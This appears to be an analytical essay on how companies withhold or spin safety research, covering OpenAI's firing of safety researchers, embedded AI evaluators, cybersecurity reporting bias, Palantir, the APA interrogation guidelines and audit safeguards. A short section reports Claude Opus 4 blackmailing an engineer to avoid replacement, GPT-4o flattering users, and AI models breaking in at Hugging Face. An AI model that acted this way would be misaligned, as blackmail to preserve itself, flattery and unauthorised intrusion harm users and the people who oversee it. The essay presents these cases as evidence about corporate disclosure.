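OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, but it did not publish the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI called the problem a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

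The researchers gave a different account in an open letter to the company's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about a less easily monitored model and say that they believe they acted within their jobs. Their accounts of the individual cases are:

| | What the researcher had been doing | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
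| Korbak | Working with METR on the investigation | OpenAI said, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR |
| Wang | Using an executive's email account for recruiting, with permission | She asked for the access to end, IT failed to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident |
| Balesni | Working with other companies to keep AI models easy to monitor | OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety groups; he says he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |

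Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while doing valuable safety work, especially if the rules are unclear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the violations were repeated and went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. "Beyond" suggests that this work was part of the complaint, which fits Korbak's account of what he heard. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish whether he shared anything he should have kept private.

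An employer may have good reasons not to discuss staff in public, but they don't explain why OpenAI would give Korbak nothing in writing, if his account is accurate. Balesni publicly invited the company to send the three its specific concerns. The written policy, the messages at issue and the dates would settle much of the dispute.

METR had published its findings in late August, so the dismissals did not suppress them. The three researchers worried most about what their former colleagues would do next. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude that they could be fired for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups. Before the three made their case on social media, an OpenAI research leader had told staff in a memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Twenty Democrats in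 the House of Representatives later asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The new programme gave more support to their warning that OpenAI might narrow outsiders' access. Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators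 but reached the same judgement about access.

### What the outside evaluators may publish

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published many of the terms it accepted for a pilot assessment of OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI will see the report before release and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell the public if these cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions.

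The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because companies often use their newest models before anyone else can. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its supervisors, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

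Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the limits on its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency." Readers still can't see the missing findings, but they know that something is missing, so they don't mistake a partial report for a complete one.

### Who gets hacked, and who gets written about

These cases all come from companies that had a leak or a public dispute, so they cannot show how common withholding is. A study of cybersecurity companies comes closer to measuring it. These companies investigate hacking for paying clients, often including governments and armed forces, and publish some of their findings.

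In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding government spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. He had been planning a campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered the day after the report. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) asked in *A tale of two cybers* how often security companies report attacks on people like Abdulaziz.

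They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which companies had written 629 and independent research centres 71. They then coded each report for its victims, the suspected attacker and how much attention it paid to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. The commercial reports divided as follows:

| Attention to attacks on civil society | Commercial reports | Share of 629 |
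|---|---|---|
| Main subject | 22 | 3% |
| Secondary subject | 30 | 5% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 5% |
| None | 547 | 87% |

Only eight of the 629 reports traced the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Citizen Lab had documented the use of such spyware against civil society in 22 countries.

The companies and the independent centres also identified different attackers. When companies attributed an attack on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named one of those three in six of 17 cases, and blamed countries such as Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia for the other 11.

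Maschmeyer and colleagues explain the pattern by how the companies make money. Public reports are free, but they advertise private reports and protection services to people who can afford them. Companies therefore prefer to report on ingenious attacks by notorious groups against wealthy or powerful victims. A researcher at one prominent firm told them that an attack needed "something unique" to earn a public report. A simple trick that steals an activist's password wouldn't impress a bank, and the activist can't afford the product, so the attack can go unreported without any client asking for that.

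The 13 per cent figure alone does not prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks are aimed at civil society. If that share were also 13 per cent, the companies' coverage would be proportionate. Reports on APT28, a group of Russian military hackers, provide better evidence. Journalists, activists and other members of civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one APT28 campaign and 36 per cent in another. They were the second-largest group of targets in both, after governments in the first and the military in the second. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and just two made it a priority. Some of the 57 may have covered a single break-in with no such victim, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

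The companies may also have failed to see the attacks. A security company learns most from computers that run its products, and a small charity may have none of them. The gap in public knowledge would then be the same even if no one withheld a finding. In at least one case, though, the company had the evidence. Trend Micro's 2018 report on a group that had attacked Tibetan activists described the group's targets as government, health care, transport and high technology. The technical appendix listed a web address used by the attackers that contained "tibetnews", but the report did not discuss it. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that this is not conclusive, and that their counts cannot prove why the companies chose as they did.

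One of the three, Ronald Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, whose work the study presents as a remedy for the companies' neglect. Foundations that support civil society paid for the research, and the study ends by calling for more independent work and more help from such funders. The three declared no conflict of interest. By medicine's standard they had one, though that doesn't make their counts wrong. They released their data, so a cybersecurity company that disagrees can recode the reports. They also acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society.

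Despite their gaps, the companies' reports let other organisations recognise an attack and repair their systems. Several companies also offer free protection to civil society. The study criticises the reports for omissions but does not accuse the companies of fabrication.

### Reporting on one's own government

The commercial reports attributed 40 attacks, none of them to the United States or a western European government. This doesn't show that the companies protected those governments, which may have attacked fewer activists. A fairer test would compare how soon American, Russian and Chinese companies reported operations now known to come from each of the three countries.

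The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The American company Symantec helped explain Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. In 2017 Symantec linked a spying group to hacking tools described in leaked CIA documents, but it did not name the CIA as the attacker. Kaspersky, a Russian company, has published research on both Russian-speaking and American spies.

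The Dutch company Fox-IT examined Regin, spying software found in the network of a Belgian telephone company and linked to British and American intelligence, but did not publish its findings. Its co-founder Ronald Prins told Mashable in 2014 that the company did not want to interfere with those agencies' operations, which he thought might serve global security. That is a serious reason not to publish, but Fox-IT's silence meant that other victims of the software had to wait for someone else to warn them.

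### Good reasons for secrecy

Some findings would do harm if a company published them in full. A working method for making a chatbot explain how to build a weapon would help criminals until the developer fixed the fault. Chatbot transcripts may identify users. A report on a hacking group can reveal that investigators are watching it, and the group may then change its methods.

A company that wants time to repair a flaw can delay publication without cancelling it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks outside assessors for such a delay. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes. The delay protects users for a while, but the maker can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

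A company could also list every safety study it completes and give a general reason for each one it withholds. Readers could then check whether the reasons fit the pattern. Suppose a company completes 40 studies, of which 30 are reassuring and ten are worrying, and withholds four to protect privacy. If privacy has nothing to do with the results, about three of the four should be reassuring. The chance that all four would be worrying is:

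(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.0023, or about 1 in 435

The comparison works less well for misuse. Finding a way round a model's safeguards is a bad result, and the details are dangerous to publish, so an honest company would withhold more of its bad results than its good ones. It could still report how often the safeguards failed and how serious the failures were, without revealing the method. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the company released the report once the danger had passed, readers could use the fingerprint to check that the report was unaltered.

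A company doing classified work may need its client's permission to publish even a list of studies. It would have the best chance of getting that permission while negotiating the contract, before either side knew which results would be embarrassing.

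## Does safety research mainly buy a good name, and how could one tell?

A company that withholds its worst results can still publish enough good research to earn a reputation for caring about safety. Critics call this reputation laundering: using respected research or ethics work to make other business look acceptable. The charge concerns the research's purpose, so it could be true even if all the company's published results are correct.

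### What the charge predicts

Almost every company likes good publicity, and a mixed motive is compatible with sound work. A drug company may test a vaccine both to save lives and to impress investors, and the trial can be a good one either way. The charge of laundering is stronger. It holds that the company would do little of the research if nobody outside heard about it, and would ignore the results whenever they threatened a sale. That leads to three predictions, though each pattern could also have an innocent cause:

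| Prediction | What an outsider would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity outruns spending | The company spends more on announcing the work than on doing it | Good research can be cheap |
| The work never constrains a sale | The company never delays a product or refuses a contract on its researchers' advice | Staff dropped the bad ideas before offering them to a client |
| Adverse results stay inside | Nearly everything the company publishes is reassuring | The client classified the rest |

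In 1999 the tobacco company Philip Morris gave $75 million to charity and then spent $100 million advertising its gifts, Michael Porter and Mark Kramer wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. Companies rarely publish comparable figures for safety research, so outsiders usually have to look at sales and at what the company releases.

A lost sale is especially informative because it costs the company money. In 2019, for example, Axon decided to keep face matching off its body cameras even though police agencies had wanted the feature.

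### Palantir's privacy team

The American company Palantir makes software that combines and searches large collections of data for intelligence agencies, armed forces and police. Courtney Bowman, who heads its privacy and civil liberties team, often represents the company in public. Bowman told the House of Lords in 2023 that designers of military AI should work out when a human needs to step in, so that systems fail safely (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)).

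In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Palantir (2026) gave its own account of how it protects people's rights. It says it reviews the risks when it takes on a customer, designs a particular use or changes a product. It also says it built data-protection features before European law required them, and later began building the laws of war into its defence software without any customer demanding it. According to the letter, its software keeps a permanent log of users' actions, which investigators can search for misuse.

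If this account is accurate, the company's privacy work has changed its products. Some of the changes also help sell the software, because European customers have to obey European privacy law. This mixed motive does not make the features less useful.

Palantir also writes that it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values, but it gives no example in the letter. When it listed its shares in 2020, it did say it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party. That refusal may have cost it sales, but it would also have pleased the American agencies it already served. A refusal that displeased one of those agencies would be better evidence for its claim.

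Palantir could have refused to work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports migrants. In 2025 ICE agreed to pay the company $30 million for software that would give "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements. Thirteen former employees, including one from the privacy team, then condemned Palantir's work for the Trump administration, according to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025).

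Much of the later dispute concerns ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE find people. Palantir says ICE uses it to look up the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. It denies that the tool is for finding places where many potential detainees live. EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps, and a leaked guide with instructions for operators to turn off filters and display every target in a dataset. Palantir may be describing the use it intended, and agents may have used the tool differently, but filters that agents can turn off do little to protect people from sweeps.

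The government's description of ELITE is also narrower than the testimony. The Department of Homeland Security says the tool produces "normalized address data" and should not be a principal basis for legally significant decisions, which exempts it from stricter oversight. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that the public still lacks information about the tool's accuracy and how people review its output. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment, and that new officers could use the app before passing background checks. Those are the government's failures, but a privacy team with power over the sale could have asked for the assessment before delivery.

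In its March letter, Palantir denied building a database of protesters and said it knew of no such effort. That October, *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* (Chen, 2026) described a use that sounds very similar. Both accounts could be true, because ICE could use a general database this way even if Palantir had not built it for that purpose. EFF had asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed in response. Palantir pointed to its internal procedures and said that contracts limited what it could disclose.

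Palantir's police work has attracted similar complaints about secrecy. In 2018 The Verge reported that New Orleans police had used its software since 2012 to identify people likely to be involved in gun violence, and that key city council members did not know. Palantir had supplied the software as philanthropy, so the arrangement had not gone through public procurement.

Some privacy staff seem to want more influence over the company. According to WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They're the Bad Guys*, two team leads arranged a question session about the company's work without telling Bowman. A member of the privacy team who had worked on the ICE contract called this "very rogue" but necessary. A former employee told WIRED that Palantir was supposed to prevent abuses of civil liberties and now seemed to be enabling them. Palantir requires departing staff to sign non-disparagement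 agreements, so the public probably hears only some of their doubts.

EFF argues that companies often publicise human rights principles "while changing very little on the ground", and that Palantir's response fits this pattern. The staff's willingness to go behind their manager's back suggests that at least some of them see the team as more than publicity. But Palantir names no ICE project in its letter that the team stopped or narrowed. The evidence is consistent with the team being able to improve the product but having little say over who buys it or how they use it.

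### The psychologists and the Pentagon

The American Psychological Association (APA), the leading professional body for psychologists in the United States, had a great deal to lose by offending the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and paid for much of their research. In June 2005, after reports that American interrogators had abused detainees, an APA task force wrote ethical guidelines for psychologists who assist in interrogations. The APA's board adopted them within a week. After a 2014 book by the journalist James Risen accused the APA of colluding with the government to enable torture, the association hired David Hoffman of the law firm Sidley Austin to investigate.

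Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They concluded that the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other APA officials had colluded with military officials to issue loose guidelines that were no stricter than the military's own. The APA officials mainly wanted to win favour with the Defense Department, but they also wanted good publicity and more work for psychologists. One senior APA official, Russ Newman, took part in the process although his wife, Debra Dunivin, was the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo Bay. The APA did not disclose this conflict of interest.

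This account closely matches the charge of reputation laundering. The investigators found many emails about how to present the APA's position, but little discussion of what position would be right. The guidelines imposed no requirements on the military beyond its own, and APA officials deliberately avoided finding out whether abuse was continuing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Psychologists authorize CIA, DOD torture, says report. Does torture work?* adds that board member Diane Halpern wanted to include data showing that torture is a poor way to get information, and that the association ignored her.

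Hoffman and colleagues also rejected some of the accusations. They did not find that APA officials knew of the government's programme of "enhanced" interrogation, or that the association's links to the CIA had shaped the guidelines. In a statement responding to the report, reprinted in Social Science Space's *International Debate* (2015), the APA referred to "individual collusion and organizational failures".

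Three retired military psychologists named in Hoffman's report deny colluding with the APA and have sued him, his law firm and the association for defamation. In their *En Banc Opening Brief of Appellants*, Banks, Dunivin and James (2024) argue that military rules already banned sleep deprivation and stress positions when the task force met, and that Hoffman had documents proving it. If so, guidelines that matched the military's rules would not have permitted those abuses. They also say they worked from the inside to stop abuse, and cite an officer's testimony that Morgan Banks had a man removed from a detention facility for mistreating a detainee.

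Eight former APA presidents and 14 chairs of its ethics committee also signed open letters condemning the report. The psychologist Linda Woolf called it biased, even though she had supported a ban on psychologists' taking part in interrogations and so had no obvious reason to defend the guidelines.

The psychologists' argument is strongest against the claim that the guidelines left room for abuse. It explains less well why Behnke cleared the APA's public statements with a senior Army psychologist, as Hoffman and colleagues found, or why the APA did not disclose Newman's conflict of interest.

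Hoffman also had a client, the APA. Banks and colleagues complain that he spared board members who had been heavily involved in the events, including the head of the committee that oversaw his investigation. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not compel witnesses to talk and had no security clearance. In their favour, their report badly damaged the APA.

No court had ruled on the report's accuracy by June 2026. A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2020 under a local law against suits that burden free speech. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld that law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), but in May 2026 a panel of the same court revived the case so that the two sides could gather evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) supported the defendants' request for the full court to reconsider. The American Psychological Association (APA, 2024) argues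 that the psychologists have not shown actual malice, which requires that the defendants knew the statements were false or seriously doubted them. Even if the APA wins on that point, the report could still contain honest mistakes.

### A report on pro-Western propaganda

A company accused of using safety research to improve its reputation can point to findings that harm the company or its client. The company Graphika had helped study Russian propaganda for the US Senate. In August 2022, it and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, which describes covert accounts that used fake people and fake news outlets to promote American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia and to criticise Russia, China and Iran.

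Twitter and Meta had removed the accounts and supplied the data. The researchers did not say who had run the covert campaigns, because they lacked the technical evidence. They reported some weak links to openly American messaging, including an account that posed as a person in Iraq but had earlier claimed to work for the US military. That November, Meta said that people associated with the US military were behind the network it had removed.

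By publishing the report, Graphika risked offending a current client if it held a Defense Department contract at the time, and only future sales if it did not. The report's summary and account of methods do not mention any government clients. The researchers could also expect some of the story to come out anyway, since the platforms had already acted against the accounts.

Another finding, that the campaigns had mostly failed to attract attention, was awkward for a company that sells analysis of online manipulation, whoever its clients were. The average tweet in the data received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

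### Faults that AI developers reported themselves

AI developers have also published serious faults in their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test of Claude Opus 4 in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

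A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before release, but that the company had released it anyway because its other tests looked good. In 2026 it disclosed the far more serious break-in by its models at Hugging Face.

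Some of these disclosures were more voluntary than others. OpenAI could hardly have hidden a break-in at another company, or a chatbot whose flattery users were already mocking. But it could have kept quiet about its testers' doubts, and admitting that it had overruled them did not make its product more attractive. Anthropic could also have withheld the blackmail result, but publishing it drew a lot of attention to the company.

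Some critics think that such warnings double as advertisements. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and amplifies inflated claims about a technology. For example, a report that a model schemes to keep its job also makes the model sound formidable. If developers publish warnings mainly as advertising, we would expect them to report faults that make their models look powerful more readily than faults that make them look useless. OpenAI's account of the flattery problem does not fit that pattern, but a single case is weak evidence against the pattern. A warning that attracts customers can also be true, so readers should not dismiss it just because it is good advertising.

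Other critics focus more on what the companies sell. An introduction to an interview with Heidy Khlaaf on the AI Now Institute's website describes how OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in 2024, and how Anthropic, despite its reputation for safety, joined with Palantir to supply defence and intelligence agencies. Safety work did not keep either company out of the military market, but it did constrain Anthropic's later dealings there, since the company refused to drop its last two restrictions and lost business as a result.

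### What three published faults prove

A finding against interest proves that the company was willing to publish that finding. It does not reveal how many others the company withheld. Suppose two developers each publish three serious faults:

faults published = faults found × share released

first developer: 3 × 100% = 3

second developer: 30 × 10% = 3

Readers see the same three faults in both cases, so the number alone cannot tell them which kind of company they are dealing with.

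An outsider with access to each company's internal list of faults could tell them apart quickly. If the outsider picked two faults at random from the first company's list, both would certainly be public. At the second company, the chance that both would be public is:

(3 ÷ 30) × (2 ÷ 29) = 0.007, or 1 in 145

This works only if staff record every fault. It also measures openness rather than safety. The second company may have looked much harder for faults and repaired all 30, in which case its models could be safer than the more open company's.

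### How readers respond to a sponsor

Research can improve a company's name only if readers trust it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how doctors respond to a trial's funder by writing summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of each trial's methods and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder. Then 269 doctors rated how willing they would be to prescribe each drug.

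The odds that a doctor was willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when its trial was industry-funded as when it was government-funded (odds ratio 0.52). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 doctors were willing after a government-funded trial, about 34 would be after an industry-funded one. The doctors preferred drugs from better trials, but they marked industry trials down by a similar amount whether the methods were strong or weak.

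It may be sensible to discount strong and weak sponsored trials by a similar amount, though this may seem unfair to companies that run careful trials. The Cochrane reviewers found that good methods did not stop sponsored trials from favouring the sponsor. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the doctors' discount was the right size.

Other experiments found much less reaction to funding. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of an invented drug about equally reliable and relevant whether or not its summary disclosed industry funding, although they were generally critical of the industry.

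The Dutch psychiatrists who had received visits from drug company representatives, or had taken industry money, found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. This may be because contact with companies builds trust in their research, as the charge of reputation laundering assumes, or because psychiatrists who already trusted the industry were more willing to meet its representatives.

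## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

Doctors trusted a trial less when they learned that a drug company had paid for it, but nobody could tell whether they discounted it by the right amount. Disclosure leaves that judgement to the reader. Stricter safeguards limit what the researcher, sponsor or client can do, and a few have been properly tested.

### Disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, then received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

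Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the incentive and $24 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice by about $6 after disclosure, instead of $3, but this did not make up for the greater exaggeration, so their average estimate rose from about $17 to $18. That was further above the $14 average among people whose advisers were paid for accuracy. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or they may have expected the discount and tried to offset it.

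Disclosure can also have too little effect. John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 838 peer reviewers at a journal of emergency medicine. Reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts of interest rated the papers about the same as reviewers who did not.

Disclosure may work better on the person making it. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that more advisers turned down a conflict of interest when they would have to disclose it. A firm that must publish its client list may similarly decide that a campaign contract is not worth the embarrassment. This only works if the firm must disclose the contract before signing or soon afterwards.

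A firm can often name a military client without describing the work, as Faculty did with the Ministry of Defence. If the contract is secret, readers cannot tell whether the firm has no military client or is not allowed to disclose one.

### Registering the plan in advance

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later (8 per cent) did. By then, researchers had begun to register their main outcome publicly before they had results.

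Twelve of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, the researchers could have presented some of those benefits as the main result.

The comparison does not prove that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart treatment had improved, so a new drug had less to add, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to report a benefit.

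Someone also has to compare the registered plan with the paper. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter. The journals published only 23 of the letters. Meta's election researchers did disclose their three dozen departures from their plan.

A company can register a classified test without revealing it, by publishing a digital fingerprint of the plan or depositing a sealed copy with someone cleared to read it. An official or a court could later compare the plan with the result, though the public could not.

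### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the others under the old rules:

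| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the readings | Usually nobody | Other technicians, who revisited a random sample of plants |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus pay in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

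Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully on plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

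The researchers changed several things together, so they could not say how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than many auditors had charged before, which gave them more time to do the work properly. The combination worked, but a developer that copied only the central pool might benefit much less.

This arrangement could work under considerable secrecy because it did not depend on publishing the readings. It needed a regulator that wanted accurate results and a second team with access to the same chimneys. For a classified AI system, a second team with security clearance could repeat a random sample of the tests. But choosing testers at random would achieve little if the client preferred a false pass and controlled the pool of testers.

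### Payment by both sides

The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation founded in 1980, gets its core funding in roughly equal parts from the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. One committee of scientists selects the studies and another reviews the results. The institute publishes the findings whether or not the sponsors like them.

The Health Effects Institute faced a serious test in the 1990s. A Harvard study of six American cities had found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. Industry groups facing stricter air-quality rules demanded the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange a reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski received the original records and in 2000 reported a difference of 28 per cent.

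The institute has also published results that suited vehicle makers. In 2015 it reported that lifelong exposure to exhaust from new diesel engines had not caused lung cancer in rats, unlike exhaust from older engines in earlier studies. These cases show that a jointly funded institute can publish findings unwelcome to either side. Nobody has randomly assigned studies to joint and single funding, so the institute's committees may explain this more than its funding does.

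The Harvard reanalysis is a useful precedent for confidential material, because critics accepted a trusted team's access as a partial substitute for their own. The funding model is harder to apply to military AI, because an army and its supplier may both want to hear that a system is ready, whereas a regulator and a car maker often want different findings about exhaust.

### Bans on other business

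In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling clients many other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. American securities rules generally prohibit auditors from having direct business relationships with the companies they audit, apart from ordinary purchases. Under such rules, using Claude would not stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, but the two companies' joint business group probably would.

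The evidence on whether selling other services to clients corrupts audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulated earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between fees for those services and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail.

The evidence for inspection is stronger. The 2002 law also created a board to inspect auditors' work, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. This agrees with the Gujarat result that auditors report more candidly when someone may check them, although the comparison was not randomized and countries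 that admit inspectors differ in other ways.

American procurement rules address a closer parallel to safety research for government clients. They restrict contractors from evaluating their own or competitors' products, writing requirements that favour their own bid, and using inside information to win a contract. A losing bidder can challenge an award, and its lawyers can often see confidential documents under a protective order, so the rules can work without full public disclosure. But they are designed to protect the government as a buyer, so they do little for bystanders who may be harmed by the system it buys.

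### The rules proposed for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer.
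2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to limited, temporary redactions, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board.
4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding should continue after them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

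The forum had published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues quote its requirement of "sufficient technical access" to assess the features under test. They object that the standard does not specify which kind of access is enough for which purpose, and propose three levels. These range from only questioning the model and reading its answers to examining its internal workings and retraining it.

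SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, asks for versions of a model without safety filters and says so publicly if it considers its access inadequate. It sometimes accepts payment from companies for testing costs, but it discloses the payment and never makes it depend on the result.

Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in the standard. Its check on evaluators' employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, so someone could assess a developer while negotiating a salary with it. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. It also barely addresses relatives and friends, or donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He thinks the hope of being invited back can also bias an evaluator, which rules about present payments do not address.

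Brundage and colleagues propose closing some of these gaps with waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for frontier developers generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend the second-lowest, at which auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects accountants. Several co-authors work for organisations that could be hired for such audits, but inspection would burden those organisations as well as make them more credible.

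In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which Anthropic will pay, seems not to meet the last requirement unless the fees are too small to matter to a company of its size.

None of these rules clearly covers an evaluator's work for defence or political clients. Anthropic's independence criterion concerns ties to the developer. SecureBio promises to disclose other potential conflicts, but that promise, like the open letter's general clause, covers a contract with an army or a political party only if the evaluator considers the contract a conflict. Brundage and colleagues want a broader standard, but theirs does not specify which clients an auditor must disclose or refuse.

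### What happened when METR went inside

METR's record is more informative than the written standards because METR has worked with developers under several different arrangements. In a pilot covering February and March 2026, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left the pilot without METR telling anyone.

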